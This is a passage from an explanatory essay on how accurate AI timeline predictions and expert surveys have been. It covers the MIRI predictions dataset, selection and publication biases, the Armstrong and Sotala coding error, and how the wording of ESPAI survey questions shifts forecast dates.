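# AI Impacts' studies of how accurate AI predictions and expert surveys have been

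## The collection of past predictions, and whether early ones were too optimistic

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that collects evidence about when artificial intelligence might match human abilities and what would follow if it did. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument. The founders narrowed it to AI once they saw how little anyone had researched or written down about questions that many decisions, including their own, depended on. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It mostly publishes web pages, each on one question or body of evidence, which the staff intend to keep revising. AI Impacts lists AI researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers as its intended readers.

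Many people think AI researchers have always promised human-level AI too soon, so we should discount their current forecasts. Human-level AI loosely means AI that can do roughly what humans can do intellectually, though each forecaster defines it a little differently. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, described early AI predictions as famous for their absurd optimism, and then asked whether they deserved that reputation. In this literature, "optimistic" means only that someone expects AI sooner and "pessimistic" that someone expects it later, and neither word implies that AI would turn out well or badly.

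The belief that early AI predictions were too optimistic rests on a handful of quotations. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would reach and pass human intelligence in 1978. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing the history for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources and found that some of these quotations are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests. Simon went on to say that people would keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, which suggests he did not mean human-level AI. Minsky denied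 having made the statement in *Life*, and the article is unreliable in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Good did make his prediction, though by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Quotations cannot show whether early predictions were too optimistic, because anyone can pick ones that suit their case. A fair test needs a systematically compiled list of forecasts that keeps public statements separate from survey answers. People choose to make public statements, in a book, talk or interview, whereas survey respondents are approached by a researcher, answer more or less anonymously, and might never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that a much larger share of people will answer a survey than will offer a prediction in public. Surveys therefore leave less room for selection bias, the distortion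 that arises when the people or statements on record are not typical of those that could have been recorded.

### The MIRI dataset

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, dating back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed these 95. To make them comparable, Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the 50% year if the forecaster gave one. For a survey, he used the median expert's answer, so a poll of dozens of people had the same weight as one remark in an interview.

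AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how the group then cut the 95 entries to 65. The group removed the large surveys because a survey median is a different sort of thing from one person's public statement. It also removed duplicates and kept some, but not all, of the predictions when one person had made several within ten years. It dropped a few entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and others that had been collected in a biased way it could not correct. It also added some predictions that the original search had missed. The cuts made little difference overall. The median of Armstrong's single-year figures stayed at 2030, while the mean, which a few extreme dates dominate, rose from 2040 to 2046.

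AI Impacts also replaced the single year with a pair of years, because people rarely state forecasts as probabilities. The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year by which a person's statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year by which it implies that human-level AI is less likely than not. A prediction that AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both, while a prediction that AI will not be here by 2080 gets a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY. A prediction that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, although the person who made it surely expected AI much earlier.

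The last case shows why a minPY is only an upper bound on the date by which someone gives AI even odds. Suppose a woman thinks AI will more likely than not exist by 2020, and an interviewer asks her whether it will exist in 2060. She says yes, so the dataset records a minPY of 2060, although her even-odds date is 2020 or earlier. Similarly, a maxIY is only a lower bound. Across the collection, the median minPY is 2037 and the median maxIY is 2033. The medians are probably so close because many people named a single year, which counts as both.

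### Statements before and after 2000

In the edited dataset, the distance between a prediction and its predicted date hardly grew over the decades. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years to the predicted date (the minPY), so the year accounts for less than 2% of the variation in distance. If the pioneers had been too optimistic, as is commonly believed, and later forecasters had learned from them, the distance should have grown more.

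The group also split the predictions at the year 2000 and compared the shares of earlier and later forecasters who expected AI within a given number of years. For any number of years, the two shares differ by at most about 15 percentage points. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, a gap of that size is fairly likely by chance.

This result is weaker than it may look. AI Impacts' group sizes add up to 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 from later. With samples that small, the standard test for comparing two distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) would need a gap of nearly 40 percentage points to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, so a real shift of 20 points could go undetected. Most of the predictions were also made within twenty years of one another, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so the comparison is mainly between the 1990s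 and the years around 2010 and provides little evidence about the 1960s.

The dataset has six predictions from the 1960s and 1970s, and all six put AI less than 30 years away, the median distance for the whole collection. If each prediction had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, the probability of all six falling below it would be (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64, about 1.6%. AI Impacts therefore considers the very early forecasts probably more optimistic than the rest.

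But the calculation assumes that the six judgments were independent, which is doubtful. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by origin and found that about 70% come from three clusters. Five are forecasts from before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen come from a close group of futurists who talked on mailing lists from the 1990s on. Another 23 come from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, asking everyone more or less the same questions. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, which must be a slip for 19 if the total is 65.) The early scientists knew each other's opinions. When Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within his lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. If the six early statements are more like three separate judgments, the chance of their all landing on the near side rises to 1 in 8, so that result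 would not be surprising.

The collection may also underrepresent people who expected slow progress, since they may have had less reason to write about timing. Muehlhauser reports that most early AI publications do not mention timing at all. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He gave no year, so his remark cannot be used as a data point, unlike Good's predicted date of 1978. Muehlhauser also found several datable forecasts that the collection lacks, and he suspects that people searching from within a different social network would have found a fairly different set.

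The six statements are decent evidence that some prominent founders expected AI much too soon, but we can't infer much from them about what the field as a whole expected.

### Michie's poll of 1972

An early survey, conducted in 1972, covered British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". One question was how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level. Donald Michie, who headed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, included a chart of answers in his 1973 *Nature* article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. He warned that there was no objective basis for prediction and that one could only record subjective opinion.

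Muehlhauser gives the results of Michie's survey from a table that another group of researchers printed in 1973. About 27% of respondents answered twenty years or less, 32% chose fifty years (which Muehlhauser reads as anything from twenty to fifty), and 42% said more than fifty. The median answer was therefore fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts compared this with the ten surveys since 2005 that report a comparable median, and Michie's median was the third longest of the eleven. Recent medians mostly fall between twenty and forty years.

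Grace and the comparison of old and new predictions give the number of respondents as 63, while AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) and *Michie Survey* give 67. Michie's own article confirms that 67 people took part. Perhaps only 63 of them answered this question, but AI Impacts does not explain the difference. *Michie Survey* also contains a more important error. It states that almost all participants expected to wait over twenty years, which cannot be right if more than a quarter answered twenty or less.

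The coarse answer options are a more serious limitation. The form seems to have offered nothing between twenty and fifty years, so a person who thought thirty-five had to round. If the 32% who chose fifty actually held views spread evenly between twenty and fifty, the median would fall from fifty years to about 42, which is still no sooner than experts have predicted in this century. The 1972 group would look clearly more optimistic than later groups only if most of those who chose fifty meant something close to twenty.

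The poll also carries more weight because it covered 63 people, while Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the unedited MIRI collection. She argued that if the poll and these statements disagree, the people who made the statements are the outliers. She granted that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, but said they seem to have moved quite quickly to something like present-day views, rather than predicting "twenty years" every year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began.

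That seems about right, with two reservations. First, by 1972 researchers had had sixteen years in which to lose some of their optimism. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that most histories agree the field had become more cautious by the early to mid 1970s. The poll therefore dates from the end of the enthusiastic period and doesn't show what a similar group would have said in 1960. Second, computer scientists "close to" the field are a broader and perhaps less enthusiastic group than its founders, so some of the contrast may come from who answered rather than when.

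The history casts doubt on the word "always" in the common belief. The second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Muehlhauser notes that the search behind the MIRI dataset found only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power. People oversold AI in those years, but few of them promised human-level AI by a given date. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) summarizes the group's position that forecasts look fairly similar over time, except for a handful of very early and somewhat optimistic ones.

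Michie's 1972 respondents were no more optimistic than later groups, but a majority of them were still too optimistic. When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year answers pointed to 2022, when no machine had adult human intelligence across the board. That brought the share of respondents who had named too early a date to about 59%.

### The argument from failed predictions

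Armstrong and Sotala had tried to judge current forecasts by past ones more directly. They took the 15 predictions in their database whose dates had passed and plotted how many years ahead each predicted date had been. The plot closely resembled those for experts and non-experts in the whole database, so they concluded that recent predictions quite likely suffer from the same biases and errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts later cast doubt on the match between experts and non-experts because of errors in the analysis.

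AI Impacts objected that selection distorts the comparison, and illustrated this with a hypothetical example. In the example, people make three forecasts in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one that AI will arrive in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty, and AI has not arrived by the end of 2010.

| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
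| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, open | 2030, open |
| 2010 | 2020, open | 2030, open | 2040, open |

Six of the twelve forecasts have failed: three of ten years, two of twenty and one of thirty. The failed forecasts average 16.7 years, compared with 20 for all twelve. Forecasters' habits didn't change over the thirty years. The failed forecasts are shorter on average only because short forecasts come due first.

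A resemblance between failed predictions and all predictions would therefore point to a difference between old and new forecasters, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. In this example, the two sets would match only if the 2010 forecasters made no thirty-year predictions and two ten-year predictions for every twenty-year one. The distortion would disappear if the forecasts were short compared with the time between them, for example if each group in the table had made its predictions a century after the previous one. In the MIRI dataset, forecast lengths and the time between forecasts are both around twenty years, so the distortion applies in full.

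The objection defeats the original inference, but it is less clear that it supports the opposite conclusion, that forecasters did change. AI Impacts briefly draws that conclusion before turning to its direct comparison of early and late statements, which shows little change. Fifteen failures are too few to settle the question. With the proportions in the table, unchanged habits would produce seven or eight ten-year forecasts among fifteen failures, while a random draw from all forecasts would produce five. Nobody could reliably see a difference of two or three forecasts in a bar chart, so the resemblance that struck Armstrong and Sotala is compatible with either changed or unchanged habits.

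A list of failed forecasts also can't show whether forecasters tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proven wrong only by being too early. Every failed forecast on record is therefore too optimistic, and this would be true even if forecasters as a group were much too pessimistic.

### What an unchanging distance implies

If the direct comparison is right, people have kept putting AI about the same distance ahead. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts rates this as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore what happens around them. Many others take it as a sign that forecasters were never looking at any evidence. One version of this suspicion is that they favour a date near enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for it, since 21 of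 62 expert predictions fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. AI Impacts accepts that there may be a slight bunching around twenty years, but sees little evidence that a bias causes it.

A sensible forecaster can give the same answer decade after decade. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it still has not arrived after n years is 0.97^n, which drops below one half at n = 23. In 1970, this person would predict AI in about 23 years. If it had not arrived by 1993, they could say "about 23 years" again without contradicting themselves. The first date would have passed without AI, but with a 3% yearly chance, that happens about half the time.

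An attentive forecaster would revise the 3% over time, lowering it after decades without success and raising it as computers get faster and methods improve. These changes could roughly cancel, and the predicted date would then stay about the same number of years away despite careful thought. Someone who saw only the dates couldn't distinguish this forecaster from one who says "twenty-odd years" out of habit.

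## Whose predictions get recorded, and how far that pulls dates earlier

The median of a collection of forecasts depends heavily on whose forecasts it includes. AI Impacts divided the people in the MIRI dataset into AGI researchers (who work directly on artificial general intelligence), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. Paul Christiano sorted them using what he knew about them and some online searching. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, called the procedure quick and imprecise. Christiano did not think he had looked at anyone's predicted date before classifying them, though he probably already knew some of the dates.

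For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts gives these median minPYs (minimum probable years):

| Group | People | Median minPY |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The last two groups are too small to learn much from. With six people, the median is halfway between the third and fourth dates, so one person changing their mind could move it by decades. Grace also suspected that Christiano was more likely to call someone a futurist if they sounded confident about futuristic technology, in which case the futurists' optimism would partly result from how he classified people.

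The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is better supported. The medians are 18 years apart, and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the gap grows from about five years among each group's earliest predictions to at least sixty among the latest. Of the 13 AGI researchers, 11 (about 85%) predicted an earlier date than the median AI researcher. If the two groups had the same views, a split this lopsided in either direction would still occur about one time in twelve, so even this gap is not certain.

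AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers looked more optimistic only because they had made their predictions in earlier years. Timing probably explains little of the difference. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 10 AGI researchers and 13 other AI researchers among Kruel's interviewees, so most of both groups answered in 2011 or 2012.

### Why AGI researchers expect AI sooner

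Grace considered three explanations for why AGI researchers are more optimistic than other AI researchers about how soon human-level AI will arrive. The simplest is selection. People who already think human-level AI is near are more likely to go into AGI, so AGI researchers would be more optimistic even if everyone were reasonable and equally well informed. Grace found it hard to imagine that this had no effect. The second is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. The third is expertise. Human-level AI may really be close, and the people nearest the work may see this before other AI researchers do, and then the public.

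Expertise would be a reason to trust AGI researchers more than others, while the other two explanations, the planning fallacy and selection, are reasons to discount their predictions. Grace asked whether the shape of each group's distribution could show which explanation is right. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction. Selection would make the AGI researchers' dates look like the early part of the AI researchers' dates. Expertise might remove dates that insiders know to be wrong, or produce a narrower range of dates.

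She concluded that all three explanations would produce similar graphs and roughly fit the data. To see why, suppose seven AI researchers expect to wait 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 120 years for AI. If AGI researchers halve every wait, theirs run from 5 to 60 years, with a median of 20. If only people who expect AI within 40 years go into AGI, the waits are 10, 20, 30 and 40, with a median of 25. If AGI researchers instead have evidence that rules out anything beyond 40 years, their waits could be the same four numbers. In every case the median falls by 15 or 20 years and the gap is widest among the latest dates, as in the real data. No analysis of 13 dates could separate the three explanations, and even unlimited data of this kind could not separate the last two.

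Researchers might be able to test for selection by asking students to predict dates before they choose a specialty. Only selection would require the future AGI researchers to be more optimistic from the start. AI Impacts had no such data.

### From a gap to a bias

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades". In its simple model, a person's view of when AI will arrive depends partly on knowledge and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, experts will expect AI sooner than randomly chosen people would after learning the same facts. This applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgment, as most AI forecasts do.

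AI Impacts used the gaps between groups' predictions to estimate how large the bias could be. It could think of several reasons why the more specialized group would be too optimistic and few reasons for the reverse, so it treated each gap as a probable upper limit on the bias: about two decades for AGI researchers relative to other AI researchers, and several more decades for AI researchers relative to everyone else. Some of each gap should come from excess pessimism in the less specialized group, but that group is much larger, so losing its optimists changes its average little. If AGI researchers are a tenth of the field and expect AI 18 years sooner than the rest, the whole field's average is only 1.8 years earlier than the rest's, which leaves 16.2 of the 18 years as the AGI researchers' own bias.

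That reasoning is sound if the groups are equally well informed, but this is disputed. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation for the differences, which therefore do not strongly imply a bias. Yet in its conclusion, it uses the upper limit on the bias as its estimate. If better information accounted for half of the 18-year gap, the bias would be about eight years.

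The estimate of "decades" also depends on the gap between AI researchers and others, which is based on six people. Expertise is most plausible as an explanation for this gap, because AI researchers presumably know more about AI than outsiders. Without that gap, the effect on the whole collection is moderate. The median for all predictions since 2000 is 2042, nine years earlier than for AI researchers outside AGI. A survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also gives some evidence against a large gap between insiders and outsiders. Computer scientists and other academics in the survey held fairly similar views, though AI Impacts mentions it without having looked into it closely.

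Finally, the argument compares people's predictions with each other, not with the date when AI arrives. Selection can make AGI researchers predict earlier dates than equally informed people even if everyone's dates, theirs included, are too late. I think the direction of the selection effect is very plausible, but the data give only a loose upper limit on its size.

### The misread column

For several years, a published result suggested that experts and other people did not differ in their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts" and found the two sets almost identical. For example, 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They took this as a strong hint that both groups used similar psychological procedures, and saw no sign that expertise added anything.

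Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison rested on a spreadsheet mistake. The public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert, but it had eight for how the person had reached the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Under "expert authority", 62 entries were marked and 33 were not.

That label seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. The other 33 entries therefore mixed experts who gave arguments with non-experts who did not cite experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable 1970 *Life* article, counted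 as an expert. Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, and another thirty doubtful for other reasons, but judged these problems enough to make the result worthless as evidence about experts.

She did not have time to redo the analysis with a correct classification. Stuart Armstrong supplied a partial replacement, using AI Impacts' four groups and predictions from all periods:

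| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong concluded that AGI researchers are optimistic and resemble futurists, while "others" are pessimistic. He also concluded that every group except "others" still favours dates 10 to 25 years away. He warned that the data were incredibly sparse. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, so the 13% for "others" represents one person.

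Those counts also allow a rough version of the comparison that Armstrong and Sotala intended to make. If AGI and AI researchers count as experts and everyone else as non-experts, 13 of 35 experts (37%) and 8 of 23 non-experts (35%) named a date 10 to 25 years away. So the original finding may be correct on this measure even though it was derived incorrectly, but only because each side combines an optimistic group with a more pessimistic one. The two sides differ more on very distant dates, which 17% of the experts and 30% of the non-experts chose, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance.

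Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. In a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala blamed a miscommunication about what the coding meant, and noted that Grace could catch the mistake only because they had published their data. He maintained that the wide disagreement among experts, the many failed predictions, and psychological research on when people develop expertise still supported their broader conclusion that AI experts are not good at predicting timelines. The disagreement is good evidence that many individual forecasts are wrong, but the failed predictions are weaker evidence, since only forecasts that were too early can have failed so far.

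### Predictions that nobody records

Selection also happens after people form their views, because some never state them publicly and collectors miss some statements. AI Impacts describes several ways this could favour early dates. People who expect AI soon have more reason to worry about it, and publishers have more reason to print their predictions. People also prefer to say things that others don't already believe, but this should bring out unusually late predictions as well as unusually early ones, so it need not shift the median.

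The most interesting problem is the neglect of people who predict that AI will not arrive by a given date. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet against it. Both predictions concerned the same date, but the original MIRI dataset recorded only Kurzweil's.

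The dataset also contained several predictions of exactly 70 years, from a group of people who apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers recorded the first answer as a prediction and ignored the other two, so the group could only add predictions of 70 years, whatever its members believed.

A careful collector can correct such cases, but can't correct for people with later dates who never state them. AI Impacts imagines ten authors writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the rest have no reason to. If each author expects AI in the middle of their decade, the true median is 2050, but the median of the recorded predictions is 2025.

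AI Impacts says it has at least partly removed this bias from its edited dataset. A prediction of "not by 2029" now counts as a maxIY. But someone who makes only that kind of prediction has no minPY, so they are still missing from any median of minPYs, including all the group medians above. The group sizes add up to 59 of the 65 people in the dataset, which suggests about six are missing for this reason. Adding them would probably move the overall median somewhat later.

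### Surveys against statements

To measure the publication biases, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. Surveys are less prone to selection, partly because most people agree to take one before they see the question about AI.

AI Impacts used six sources. Kruel's interviews gave separate figures for AGI researchers and other AI researchers. AGI-09 polled 21 people connected with a 2009 AGI conference, and the FHI survey covered 35 people at a 2011 conference on the effects of AGI. Klein's 2007 poll had 888 respondents, about whom little is known. AI@50 was an informal poll at a 2006 conference, and William Bainbridge's 2005 survey asked 26 technology experts. When a survey included two kinds of people, AI Impacts gave a range for the comparable statements.

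| Survey | Median in similar statements | Median in survey | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts summarizes these results inconsistently. In one short analysis, it says that surveys give dates "roughly a decade" later, then that they are zero to two decades later, and finally that the bias in statements is probably less than a decade. It does not show how it got these figures, but the table could support any of them. The four numerical differences range from about zero to about two decades and average 9.75 years. If the three surveys in range count as zero, the average of all seven rows is 5.6 years.

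A discrepancy in the median for "others" matters more than the choice of average. The table uses 2062, but the group medians give 2101. Using 2101 changes the Bainbridge difference from +23 to −16 and makes the four differences average exactly zero. AI Impacts (2015) kept both numbers in the wiki version of the analysis, last updated in December 2020, without explaining why they differ. Perhaps 2062 is the median for all nine "others", including three from before 2000, but the table's figures for the other groups come only from later predictions.

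The comparison is weaker still because Kruel's interviewees are in both columns, as AI Impacts acknowledges, so two of the rows largely compare people with themselves. These interviewees also make up most of the AGI and AI researchers in the "statements" column. They gave dates because an interviewer asked, so even the AGI-09 row mostly compares one set of solicited answers with another.

Some errors probably hide a real difference, so the true gap could be larger than the table shows. The figure of 2056 for AI@50 is a minimum. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% of respondents said more than 50 years and another 41% said never, so the true median was later than 2056 and may have been well outside the range. A minPY is also only an upper bound on a person's even-odds date, which surveys often ask for directly.

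Surveys are also an imperfect baseline, because many drew on enthusiasts. Muehlhauser thought only one, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's poll of the hundred most cited living AI scientists, avoided the main problems with choosing participants. Its median for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, almost the same as the 2051 from AI researchers' public statements. However, AI Impacts' own list gives 2040 for this poll, which would make its date earlier than the one from the statements. Publication bias very likely exists, because predictions that AI won't arrive by a given date easily go unrecorded, but this comparison can't show whether the bias pulls dates earlier by ten years or not at all.

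### Whether people predict AI just before they die

A better-known suspicion is that people predict exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Pattie Maes of MIT had reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. Nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

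If the law held strictly, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, so age and wait would have a strong negative correlation. In the MIRI dataset the correlation is −0.017, practically zero. A few very distant dates can distort a correlation, but simpler counts also give little support for the law. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?*, Kaj Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it.

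AI Impacts concludes that the law probably doesn't apply to predictions of human-level AI, though it might apply to predictions of uploading, which would save people from death more directly. It also treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking isn't a major influence on AI predictions. That inference goes a little far, since people can hope for AI soon for reasons unrelated to their own deaths.

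### AI Impacts' judgment in 2015

In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts combined these findings and judged that predictions were probably too optimistic by something on the order of decades. It attributed less than a decade of this to the difference between voluntary statements and surveys, and around two decades to predictions coming from groups that attract optimists. It knew of no other plausible large bias.

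AI Impacts was less sure how much information the predictions contain. They differ by about a century, so many must be wrong by decades, but together they could still be informative. Some of the disagreement may come from people forecasting different things. When Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans, Nils Nilsson answered about machines that could do around 80% of jobs, while Pei Wang had in mind a system that processes information on the same principles as people. Forecasting AI also resembles the tasks at which psychologists have found experts to be poor. AI Impacts had not investigated how poor, and it pointed out that experts predict some things very well, such as chemical reactions. Its "current guess" was that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

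The estimated bias of two decades comes from comparing AGI researchers with other AI researchers, and the estimate of less than a decade applies to voluntary statements, so a survey of ordinary AI researchers should not have either bias in full. It could still be too optimistic because optimists are more likely to go into AI, but AI Impacts had only the six "others" as evidence of that effect.

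## How the wording of survey questions changes experts' answers

Public statements come disproportionately from people who want to talk about AI timing, so in 2016 AI Impacts began surveying ordinary AI researchers. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whether or not they care about forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, which covered researchers who published in 2015 at two large machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. The 2022 survey went to a random half of those who published at the same two conferences in 2021. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and paid respondents $50 each.

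ESPAI's main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey asked only about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, so ESPAI's dates should be somewhat later for that reason alone. A smaller group of respondents is instead asked about full automation of labor, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

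AI Impacts also randomly gives each respondent one of two versions of its questions about dates. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they estimate how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 because of a typo in 2016, which AI Impacts kept to keep the surveys comparable.) Because the versions are assigned at random, any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the questions.

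Either version gives three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fits a curve to them using the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable numbers. It chooses the two numbers that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the person's probabilities. Then it averages everyone's curves in each year and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. If three people's curves are at 90%, 40% and 20% in 2047, the aggregate is 50% in 2047, although none of the three would put the probability at 50% in that year.

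| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives 2136 as the 2016 survey's date for full automation, probably because the abstract of the 2017 paper rounds 122 years to 120. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Grace said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by mid-April 2026.

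### Asking for a chance or asking for a year

In 2016 the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities version gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years. The fixed-years version asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Logically, the two questions ask for the same information.

If the chance of HLMI is the same every year until it arrives, a 30% chance within 40 years means about 0.9% a year, since 0.991^40 is about 0.7, and the total reaches 50% after about 78 years. The other group's answer implies 1.7% a year. On this assumption, the change of wording roughly halves the yearly chance and delays the date when the total reaches 50% by almost four decades.

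The 78-year figure is probably a little high. The fixed-years group gave medians of 1% for 10 years and 10% for 20, so they expected the yearly chance to rise. Even if the yearly chance only stayed at the level their answers imply for years 20 to 40, the total chance would reach 50% after about 67 years.

The 2023 answers can be compared without such extrapolation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the unprocessed answers. The median fixed-probabilities respondent put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years. The median fixed-years respondent gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, twice as far away. The aggregate curves have the same ratio, with 17 years for one version and 34 for the other.

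A regression in the 2017 paper gives a smaller estimate of the effect. Among respondents similar in region, seniority, gender and citations, those who got the fixed-probabilities version predicted waits for HLMI about 29% shorter. If the wording had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The 2016 answers about HLMI are therefore fairly weak evidence on their own. The stronger evidence is that the effect appeared again in later surveys and on other questions.

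The fixed-years version does not produce later dates on every question. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) compared the versions for ten of the survey's narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The fixed-years version gave later dates for five, equal dates for three and earlier dates for two. In a rough comparison of AI Impacts' published medians for all 32 tasks, the fixed-years version's 50% point is later for 18, the same for six, earlier for three and unclear for the other five. Some tasks had as few as 24 respondents, or about 12 per version, so chance could easily produce a few exceptions.

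AI Impacts also tried out its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. They too consistently gave later dates in the fixed-years version, so the effect isn't limited to AI experts. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence "modest" and adds that the group has not seen the bias elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper, which cites two earlier forecasting works that document differences between the versions. According to both the paper and the web page, nobody knows which version is more accurate.

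Surveys of HLMI shortly before ESPAI had used the fixed-probabilities wording, which tends to produce earlier median dates. In 2016 and 2023 the choice of wording moved the median date for HLMI by two decades or more, at least as much as the bias AI Impacts had attributed to the optimism of AGI researchers.

### Every task or every occupation

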